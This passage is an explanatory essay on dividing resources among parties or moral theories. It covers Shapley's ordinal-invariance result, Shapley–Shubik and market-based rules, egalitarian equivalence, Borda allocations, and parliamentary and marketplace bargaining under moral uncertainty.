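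A lottery over dictators fails this last test in the star systems example. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gives settlement a 60% chance and wilderness a 40% chance. The welfarist values settlement, research and wilderness at 10, 9 and 0, and the preservationist values them at 0, 6 and 10, so the lottery has an expected value of 6 for the welfarist and 4 for the preservationist. Both would prefer research for certain, which is worth 9 to the welfarist and 6 to the preservationist.

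Gibbard calls mixtures of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions. Lederer, in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, describes the strategy-proof rules as either indecisive or unfair. A person weighing moral theories can do without strategy-proofness, but parties in a negotiation may want it. They must then accept either a rule based only on first choices or one that can put resources into uses nobody would choose.

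### A share is not a chance of everything

A rule that outputs 60% and 40% can divide the star systems in those proportions, or it can use a lottery with those probabilities to give one party all of them. The two methods have the same expected value for a party whose value grows in proportion to the amount it gets, but their expected values can be very different for other parties.

Suppose the preservationist wants only a representative sample of wild star systems, and 10% would be enough. A guaranteed 40% share gives her all she wants, while a lottery with a 40% chance of winning every system leaves her with a 60% chance of getting none. If she instead needs at least half of the systems to keep a large region intact, the 40% share is worthless to her, and she would much prefer the lottery.

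Rankings of uses don't distinguish these cases. Airiau and colleagues assume that a voter who ranks a above b always wants more money to go from b to a, however much a already has, so their voters can't report wanting a to get exactly half. One workaround they mention is to include mixtures of projects among the options, so that a voter can rank a 50–50 split above either project alone. But if we then divide the budget in proportion to points, the number of mixtures we list affects the shares, just as the number of clones did.

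The difference also affects which rules are fair. A lottery has only one winner, so some people will be disappointed whatever the probabilities were. Airiau and colleagues therefore think it can make sense to give a Condorcet winner a probability of 1. With a divisible budget, that disappointment is avoidable. In the charity example, a is the Condorcet winner, but giving it the whole donation would fund only Ingrid's last choice, when the company could easily have funded something she values too.

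For Julia, only the lottery is possible, since she can't give a defendant 44.7% of a retrial.

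## Dividing a resource with ordinal information

Shares computed from Borda points depend on arbitrary choices, such as how many points to give for last place. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved that no rule for dividing something between two parties is acceptable if it uses only their rankings.

### Shapley's result for two parties

Shapley used the bargaining model that John Nash introduced in 1950. Each possible agreement gives each party a *utility*, a number that is higher for agreements the party ranks higher. If the parties fail to agree, they get the utilities of a fixed *disagreement point*. A bargaining rule takes the set of possible utility pairs and the disagreement point, and picks one pair. An *efficient* rule never picks an agreement if another would be better for one party and at least as good for the other. The efficient pairs make up the *frontier*.

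A rule that depends only on rankings must satisfy *ordinal invariance*. If we change a party's utilities in any way that preserves its ranking, the rule must pick the same agreement.

Nash's own rule doesn't satisfy this condition. It picks the agreement with the highest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must choose a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The country wants a high rate and the EU wants a low one. If their utilities are t and 1 − t, Nash's rule picks a rate of 1/2. If we replace the country's utility with √t, the country's ranking of the rates stays the same, but the rule picks 1/3.

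Shapley's proof shows that every efficient rule either has this problem or gives one party everything. Suppose two parties are dividing a thousand star systems. Each wants as many as possible for its own use, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Let u₁ and u₂ be the fractions they receive, so the frontier is u₁ + u₂ = 1. Now replace these utilities with:

v₁ = u₁²

v₂ = 2u₂ − u₂²

Both new utilities rise from 0 to 1 as the party's share does, so neither party's ranking changes. On the frontier, u₂ = 1 − u₁, which gives:

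v₂ = 2(1 − u₁) − (1 − u₁)² = 1 − u₁²

So v₁ + v₂ = 1, and the frontier is the same as before.

Suppose a rule picks the equal split, with utilities of 1/2 and 1/2. In the new numbers, the same split has utilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so ordinal invariance requires the rule to pick that pair. But the possible pairs and the disagreement point haven't changed, so the rule must also pick 1/2 and 1/2, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for any split in which both parties get something, because u₁² equals u₁ only when u₁ is 0 or 1.

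Adding weights to the model doesn't help. A party with 60% of the weight has 60% both before and after the change, so the rule still has to pick the same pair.

Safra and Samet's *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* lists the only four outcomes that survive the argument: the first party gets everything, the second gets everything, both get nothing, or both get everything, which is impossible. Shapley's *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1969) concludes that bargaining needs more than rankings because bargaining tests how badly the parties want things.

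The result doesn't apply to Borda scoring on a finite list. Kıbrıs notes that many rules satisfy ordinal invariance when the number of alternatives is finite. Scoring every possible division of the star systems also avoids the contradiction, but only by using a measure over the physical divisions, which Shapley's model doesn't include.

### The Shapley–Shubik solution for three parties

For three parties, the *Shapley–Shubik solution* is efficient, satisfies ordinal invariance and treats everyone alike. It starts with each party at its disagreement utility, then finds a new utility level for each such that any two parties could reach their new levels together if the third stayed at its old one. It repeats this step from the new levels until they converge.

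Suppose the three parties are dividing the star systems and their utilities are again equal to their shares. If one party stays at 0, the other two can have 1/2 each, so the new level is 1/2 for everyone. These levels add up to more than the whole resource. Next, one party stays at 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the other two. The levels after that are 3/8 and 5/16, and they approach 1/3.

If we square the first party's utilities, its levels become 1/4, 1/16 and 9/64, and they approach 1/9. Since 1/9 is the squared utility of a third of the star systems, the division is still the same.

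With only two parties, the steps never settle. When both levels are 0, each party could have everything if the other stayed there, so both levels rise to 1. Each would then be left with nothing if the other stayed at 1, so both fall back to 0.

The two-party proof also fails when there are three parties. It relies on changing the utilities without changing the frontier. With three parties, the new utilities of the first two would have to add up to an amount that depends only on their combined share. A continuous transformation that keeps 0 and 1 fixed can meet this condition only by leaving every utility unchanged.

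The origin of the solution is unclear. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) reports that Martin Shubik documented it in 1982 without giving a source, and that others trace it to Shapley's 1969 paper or to a 1974 working paper by Shapley and Shubik. Safra and Samet extend the solution to any number of parties. With four or more parties, several sets of levels may meet the condition in a step, so they take either the lowest or the highest level for each party, depending on the step.

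The solution is of limited use for dividing a resource between value systems. It doesn't help when there are only two, and it treats the parties symmetrically, so it can't account for different weights. If three parties each want as much as possible of the same resource, it gives each a third, which most people would have suggested without any calculation.

### Dividing by weight

Shapley's proof works because the rule may use only utilities, a restriction Kıbrıs calls *welfarism*. Under welfarism, two negotiations with the same possible utilities and the same disagreement point must have the same solution, even if one is about tariffs and the other about star systems.

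Without this restriction, the problem is easy to solve. The rule "give each party half the star systems" always produces the same division. The parties' utilities are 1/2 and 1/2 in the original numbers and 1/4 and 3/4 in the new ones, as ordinal invariance requires. We can also give each party a share equal to its weight, such as 60% and 40%. The result is efficient as long as both parties always want more. Neither party can gain by lying, because the division doesn't depend on anything they report.

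But rankings don't help determine this division. Both parties prefer a larger share to a smaller one, so they rank their own shares in the same way, and the division depends entirely on the weights.

When the parties are people or groups, their weights might reflect what they own, what they contributed, or how many members they have. These criteria can conflict, and a party that would do badly under one will probably argue for another, so the parties end up disputing the weights instead of the shares.

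If one person is unsure which moral theory is true, her credences are the obvious weights. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd considers a donor who has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. Under the response he calls Proportionality, she would divide her donations 60 to 40. This requires numerical credences, because knowing only that one theory is more likely than the other wouldn't determine the shares.

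A credence in a moral theory isn't a property right, so dividing a resource in proportion to credences needs a defence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, rely mainly on intuition. In their case Torn Up, Jane is giving away her fortune and has some credence in each of two moral theories. Under one, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and under the other, she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences, and note that some large philanthropic organizations do something similar.

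Someone who adds up expected values will usually object to splitting the resource. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming as on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the less valuable use is worth 1 on each theory, the expected value of a dollar is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 for deworming and 2.6 for soup kitchens. This is true of every dollar, so she should give everything to deworming.

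Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that someone who is morally uncertain should look for a good compromise, not the best gamble. They also doubt that the theories have a common unit, which we need to calculate 3.4 and 2.6. But the lack of a common unit wouldn't show that a theory in which we have 60% credence should get 60% of the money, so the case for Proportionality still depends on the intuition.

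Real parties' intensities are also hard to verify, which is a practical reason to ignore them. In the tariff example, if the country's true utility is √t, reporting t instead raises the rate under Nash's rule from 1/3 to 1/2, which it prefers. The EU has an incentive to misreport too. According to Kıbrıs, each party does best under Nash's rule by reporting the least concave utility function that fits its ranking, and when the parties are dividing a single good, they end up with equal shares.

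### Markets with equal budgets

Rankings are much more useful when the resource contains different kinds of things. Suppose two parties are dividing one unit of energy and one unit of raw material, and each cares only about its own share. The first party values a share with x units of energy and y units of raw material at x^0.8·y^0.2, and the second values it at x^0.2·y^0.8.

A party's ranking of bundles shows how much of one good it would trade for another. The first party values x units of energy and y units of material at x^0.8·y^0.2, so when it has equal amounts of the two, it will give up about four small units of material for one small unit of energy. Squaring these values gives x^1.6·y^0.4 but doesn't change which trades the party accepts. Exchange rates between goods are therefore ordinal information, even though they look like intensities.

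One way to use this information is to give each party the same budget in an artificial currency and find prices at which the parties buy exactly what is available. Economists call this *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*.

Each party has 50 tokens. With values of this form, a party always spends 80% of its budget on the good it cares about more. The first party spends 40 tokens on energy and 10 on material, and the second does the opposite. Total spending on each good is 50 tokens, so a unit of each must cost 50. The first party gets 0.8 of the energy and 0.2 of the material, and the second gets 0.2 and 0.8.

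We can measure how good this division is without comparing the parties' utilities. The first party's bundle has a value of 0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2, or about 0.61, so the party would be equally happy with about 61% of each good. The same is true of the second party. If they had split each good in half, each would have only 50% of everything.

Neither party would want to swap, since each could have bought the other's bundle. The first party finds the second's bundle only as good as about 26% of everything being divided.

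If the parties have different weights, we can give them different budgets. Suppose the first party has 60 tokens and spends 48 on energy and 12 on material, while the second has 40 and spends 8 on energy and 32 on material. All the energy then costs 56 tokens and all the material costs 44. The first party gets 48/56 of the energy and 12/44 of the material, or about 85.7% and 27.3%, which it values as much as 68% of each good. The second gets about 14.3% and 72.7%, which it values as much as 53% of each. Both do better than they would if the first party got 60% of each good and the second got 40%.

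The weights still determine the size of each party's budget, and the rankings determine which goods it buys. If both parties had the same values, the market would give them 60% and 40% of each good, as division by weight does.

Real parties might misreport the rates at which they would trade. Suppose budgets are equal and the first party spends only 60% of its tokens on energy, as if it valued energy less than it does. The price of energy falls, and the party gets three quarters of the energy and a third of the material. It finds this as good as 64% of everything, compared with 61% if it had reported honestly, while the second party falls to 55%.

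The market also depends on the assumption that nobody cares what happens to other parties' goods, but a preservationist who thinks settlement is a disaster does care. She might accept fewer star systems if the welfarist agreed to use his for research, but they can't make that trade in a market where each party pays only for its own bundle.

### Egalitarian equivalence

The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed another rule that uses only rankings of bundles. A division is *egalitarian-equivalent* if there is one fraction of everything that every party finds as good as its own bundle. The rule is to choose an efficient division with this property. In the example with equal weights, the market division already qualifies, since both parties are as happy as they would be with 61% of everything.

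To add weights of 60% and 40%, we can require the equivalent fractions to be in the ratio 3 to 2. The result differs from the market's, as the table shows.

| Rule with weights of 60% and 40% | First party's energy and material | Second party's energy and material | Equivalent fraction of everything for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each good by weight | 0.600, 0.600 | 0.400, 0.400 | 60%, 40% |
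| Market with unequal budgets | 0.857, 0.273 | 0.143, 0.727 | 68%, 53% |
| Weighted egalitarian equivalence | 0.882, 0.319 | 0.118, 0.681 | 72%, 48% |

The last two rules both produce efficient divisions, and both parties prefer either of them to dividing each good by weight. But the first party prefers egalitarian equivalence and the second prefers the market. So the parties can agree on their weights and know each other's rankings perfectly, and still disagree about which rule to use.

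Egalitarian equivalence also depends on the bundle we use for comparison. A natural choice is a fraction of everything, which here contains equal amounts of energy and material. Suppose we return to equal weights but use a bundle with twice as much energy as material. The first party values that bundle more highly, so it needs more to be equally well off. The first party then ends up as well off as it would be with about 72% of everything, and the second as well off as with about 48%. This is almost the same outcome as if we had kept the original bundle and changed the weights to 60% and 40%.

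Other rules of this kind use what each party owns at the start. *The Proportional Ordinal Shapley Solution for Pure Exchange Economies* (2022) constructs one whose result stays the same if the parties' utilities change but their rankings don't. Such rules help only when the parties already have separate property, which the owners of a common resource don't.

### Items that can't be divided

Darmann and Klamler (2016), in *Proportional Borda allocations*, study how to divide a resource made up of indivisible items when each party only ranks the items. They use Borda points as the items' values and call an allocation proportional if each of n parties gets items worth at least 1/n of the total points it assigns. They show that such an allocation doesn't always exist, but that under certain assumptions it does and is easy to compute.

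Suppose two parties with equal weight share four items. We give 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last, a total of 10, so each party needs at least 5 points. If both rank the items a, b, c, d, we can give one party a and d and the other b and c, so that each has exactly 5 points.

This division is proportional only because the scoring assumes equal steps between places. If both parties value the items at 10, 2, 1 and 0, the party with a and d gets 10 and the other gets 3. If they value them at 10, 9, 8 and 0, the party with a and d gets 10 and the other gets 17. The rankings are the same in both cases, so they can't show which party got the better deal.

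Rankings do better when the parties disagree. Suppose the second party ranks the items b, a, d, c instead. We can give the first party a and c and the second party b and d, so each gets its first and third choices, worth 6 points. The first party prefers a to b and c to d. If the value of a set is the sum of the values of its items, the first party must value its own set more than the other's, however strong or weak those preferences are. The same is true of the second party.

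The number of points for last place can also affect whether a proportional allocation exists. If two parties both rank three items in the order a, b, c, we can give one party a and the other b and c. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three ranks, each party gets 3 of the 6 points, so the allocation is proportional. With 2, 1 and 0 points, the party with b and c gets only 1 of the 3 points, and no other allocation is proportional either.

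### Lotteries and bargaining between moral theories

Newberry and Ord (2021) combine proportional weights with bargaining. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. Before voting, the delegates can make deals, trade votes and propose compromises. They then use *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

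A majority can't impose its favourite under this system, so even large groups have a reason to compromise. To avoid sometimes choosing an option with very little support, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the decision-maker then chooses the option with the most votes.

The bargaining depends on how strong the preferences are. In the star systems example, without a deal, a lottery gives settlement a 60% chance and wilderness a 40% chance, which is worth 6 to the welfarist. She will agree to research if she values it at 9 but refuse if she values it at 1. Her ranking of the three uses is the same in both cases, so the delegates also need to know how she ranks lotteries, which is enough to place her values on an interval scale.

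Newberry and Ord's own example has the same feature. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and permits only the pie. She has 30% in one that also counts vertebrates and permits only the linguine, 10% in one that counts all animals and permits only the curry, and 20% in one that forbids pork and permits either of the other dishes.

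Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, although My Favourite Option would choose the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. They reason that no delegate would strongly object to the curry, while many would strongly object to the pie. This argument depends on how strong the delegates' preferences are. If the delegates for human welfare cared enough about the pie, they would have no reason to give up their 40% chance of getting it.

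However, the parliament does not need a common unit for comparing losses between theories, because each delegate compares a deal with the lottery by her own theory's standards.

In *Moral Marketplace Theory*, Kaczmarek and colleagues give moral theories property instead of votes. Each theory has a representative, who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. Plant (2022) explores an earlier version of this approach in *Wheeling and dealing*. In Torn Up, the two representatives have nothing to trade, so each funds the charity their theory ranks first. This allocation uses only the credences and each theory's first choice.

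Their Procreation case is harder. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If one representative funds fertility treatment and the other funds contraception, their efforts cancel out. By both theories, spending the money on bed nets to prevent malaria would be better.

Let f, c and m be the fractions of the money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria prevention. Kaczmarek and colleagues represent the theories' values as:

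Total utilitarianism = 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism = −10f + 10c + 3m

Both values are 0 if each representative spends half the money on its own cause, and 3 if all the money goes to malaria prevention. We only need the two theories' rankings of the possible ways to spend the money to see that the second option is better for both.

Other deals are also efficient improvements. If 10% of the money goes to fertility treatment and the rest to malaria prevention, total utilitarianism gets 3.7 and anti-natalism gets 1.7. Up to about 23% could go to either fertility treatment or contraception, with the rest to malaria prevention, and neither theory would do worse than without a deal. The representatives can work out from rankings which deals are in this range, but not which one to choose.

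Kaczmarek and colleagues divide the money using Nash's rule, which gives it all to malaria prevention. Multiplying one theory's values by ten doesn't change the result, so the theories don't need a common unit. Cubing total utilitarianism's values preserves its ranking of the ways to spend the money, but Nash's rule then gives about 6.6% of the money to fertility treatment. Nash's rule therefore requires each theory to have at least an interval scale. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider only theories that have one and describe this restriction as a simplification.

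Kaczmarek and colleagues use the symmetric version of Nash's rule, so credences affect only what each representative owns at the start. Lloyd sets out an asymmetric version in an appendix to his paper, where each party's gain is raised to the power of its weight. A party with more weight can therefore also get more of the benefit from a deal.

Intensities matter even more when the options aren't divisible. In a case called Mining Safari, 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in two flooding mineshafts. A rescuer can save all the giraffes, all the canaries, or 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. She has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which these outcomes are worth 10, 20 and 16, and Shelly Kagan's, on which they are worth 10, 5 and 8 because canaries have a lower moral status.

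Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket instead of a share. A coin flip between saving the giraffes and saving the canaries is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Saving some of each is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so both representatives prefer it. If saving some of each were worth only 14 on Singer's view, that view's ranking of the outcomes would be the same, but its representative would prefer the coin flip.

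Rankings can sometimes replace part of this information if we combine several decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss bargaining models of this kind in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, and Kaczmarek and colleagues respond to one of their examples. In the example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

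If the representatives bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade, and the result under Nash's rule is a coin toss both times. If they bargain over both decisions together, each concedes the decision it cares less about, so Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk.

Borda scoring gives the same answer when we rank the four combinations. Both theories rank that combination second, so it scores 1. Each theory's top-ranked combination is the other's lowest-ranked, so both score 0. Killing the one and helping the homeless comes third in both rankings, so it scores −1. Unlike rankings of the separate decisions, rankings of the combinations show which issue matters more under each theory.
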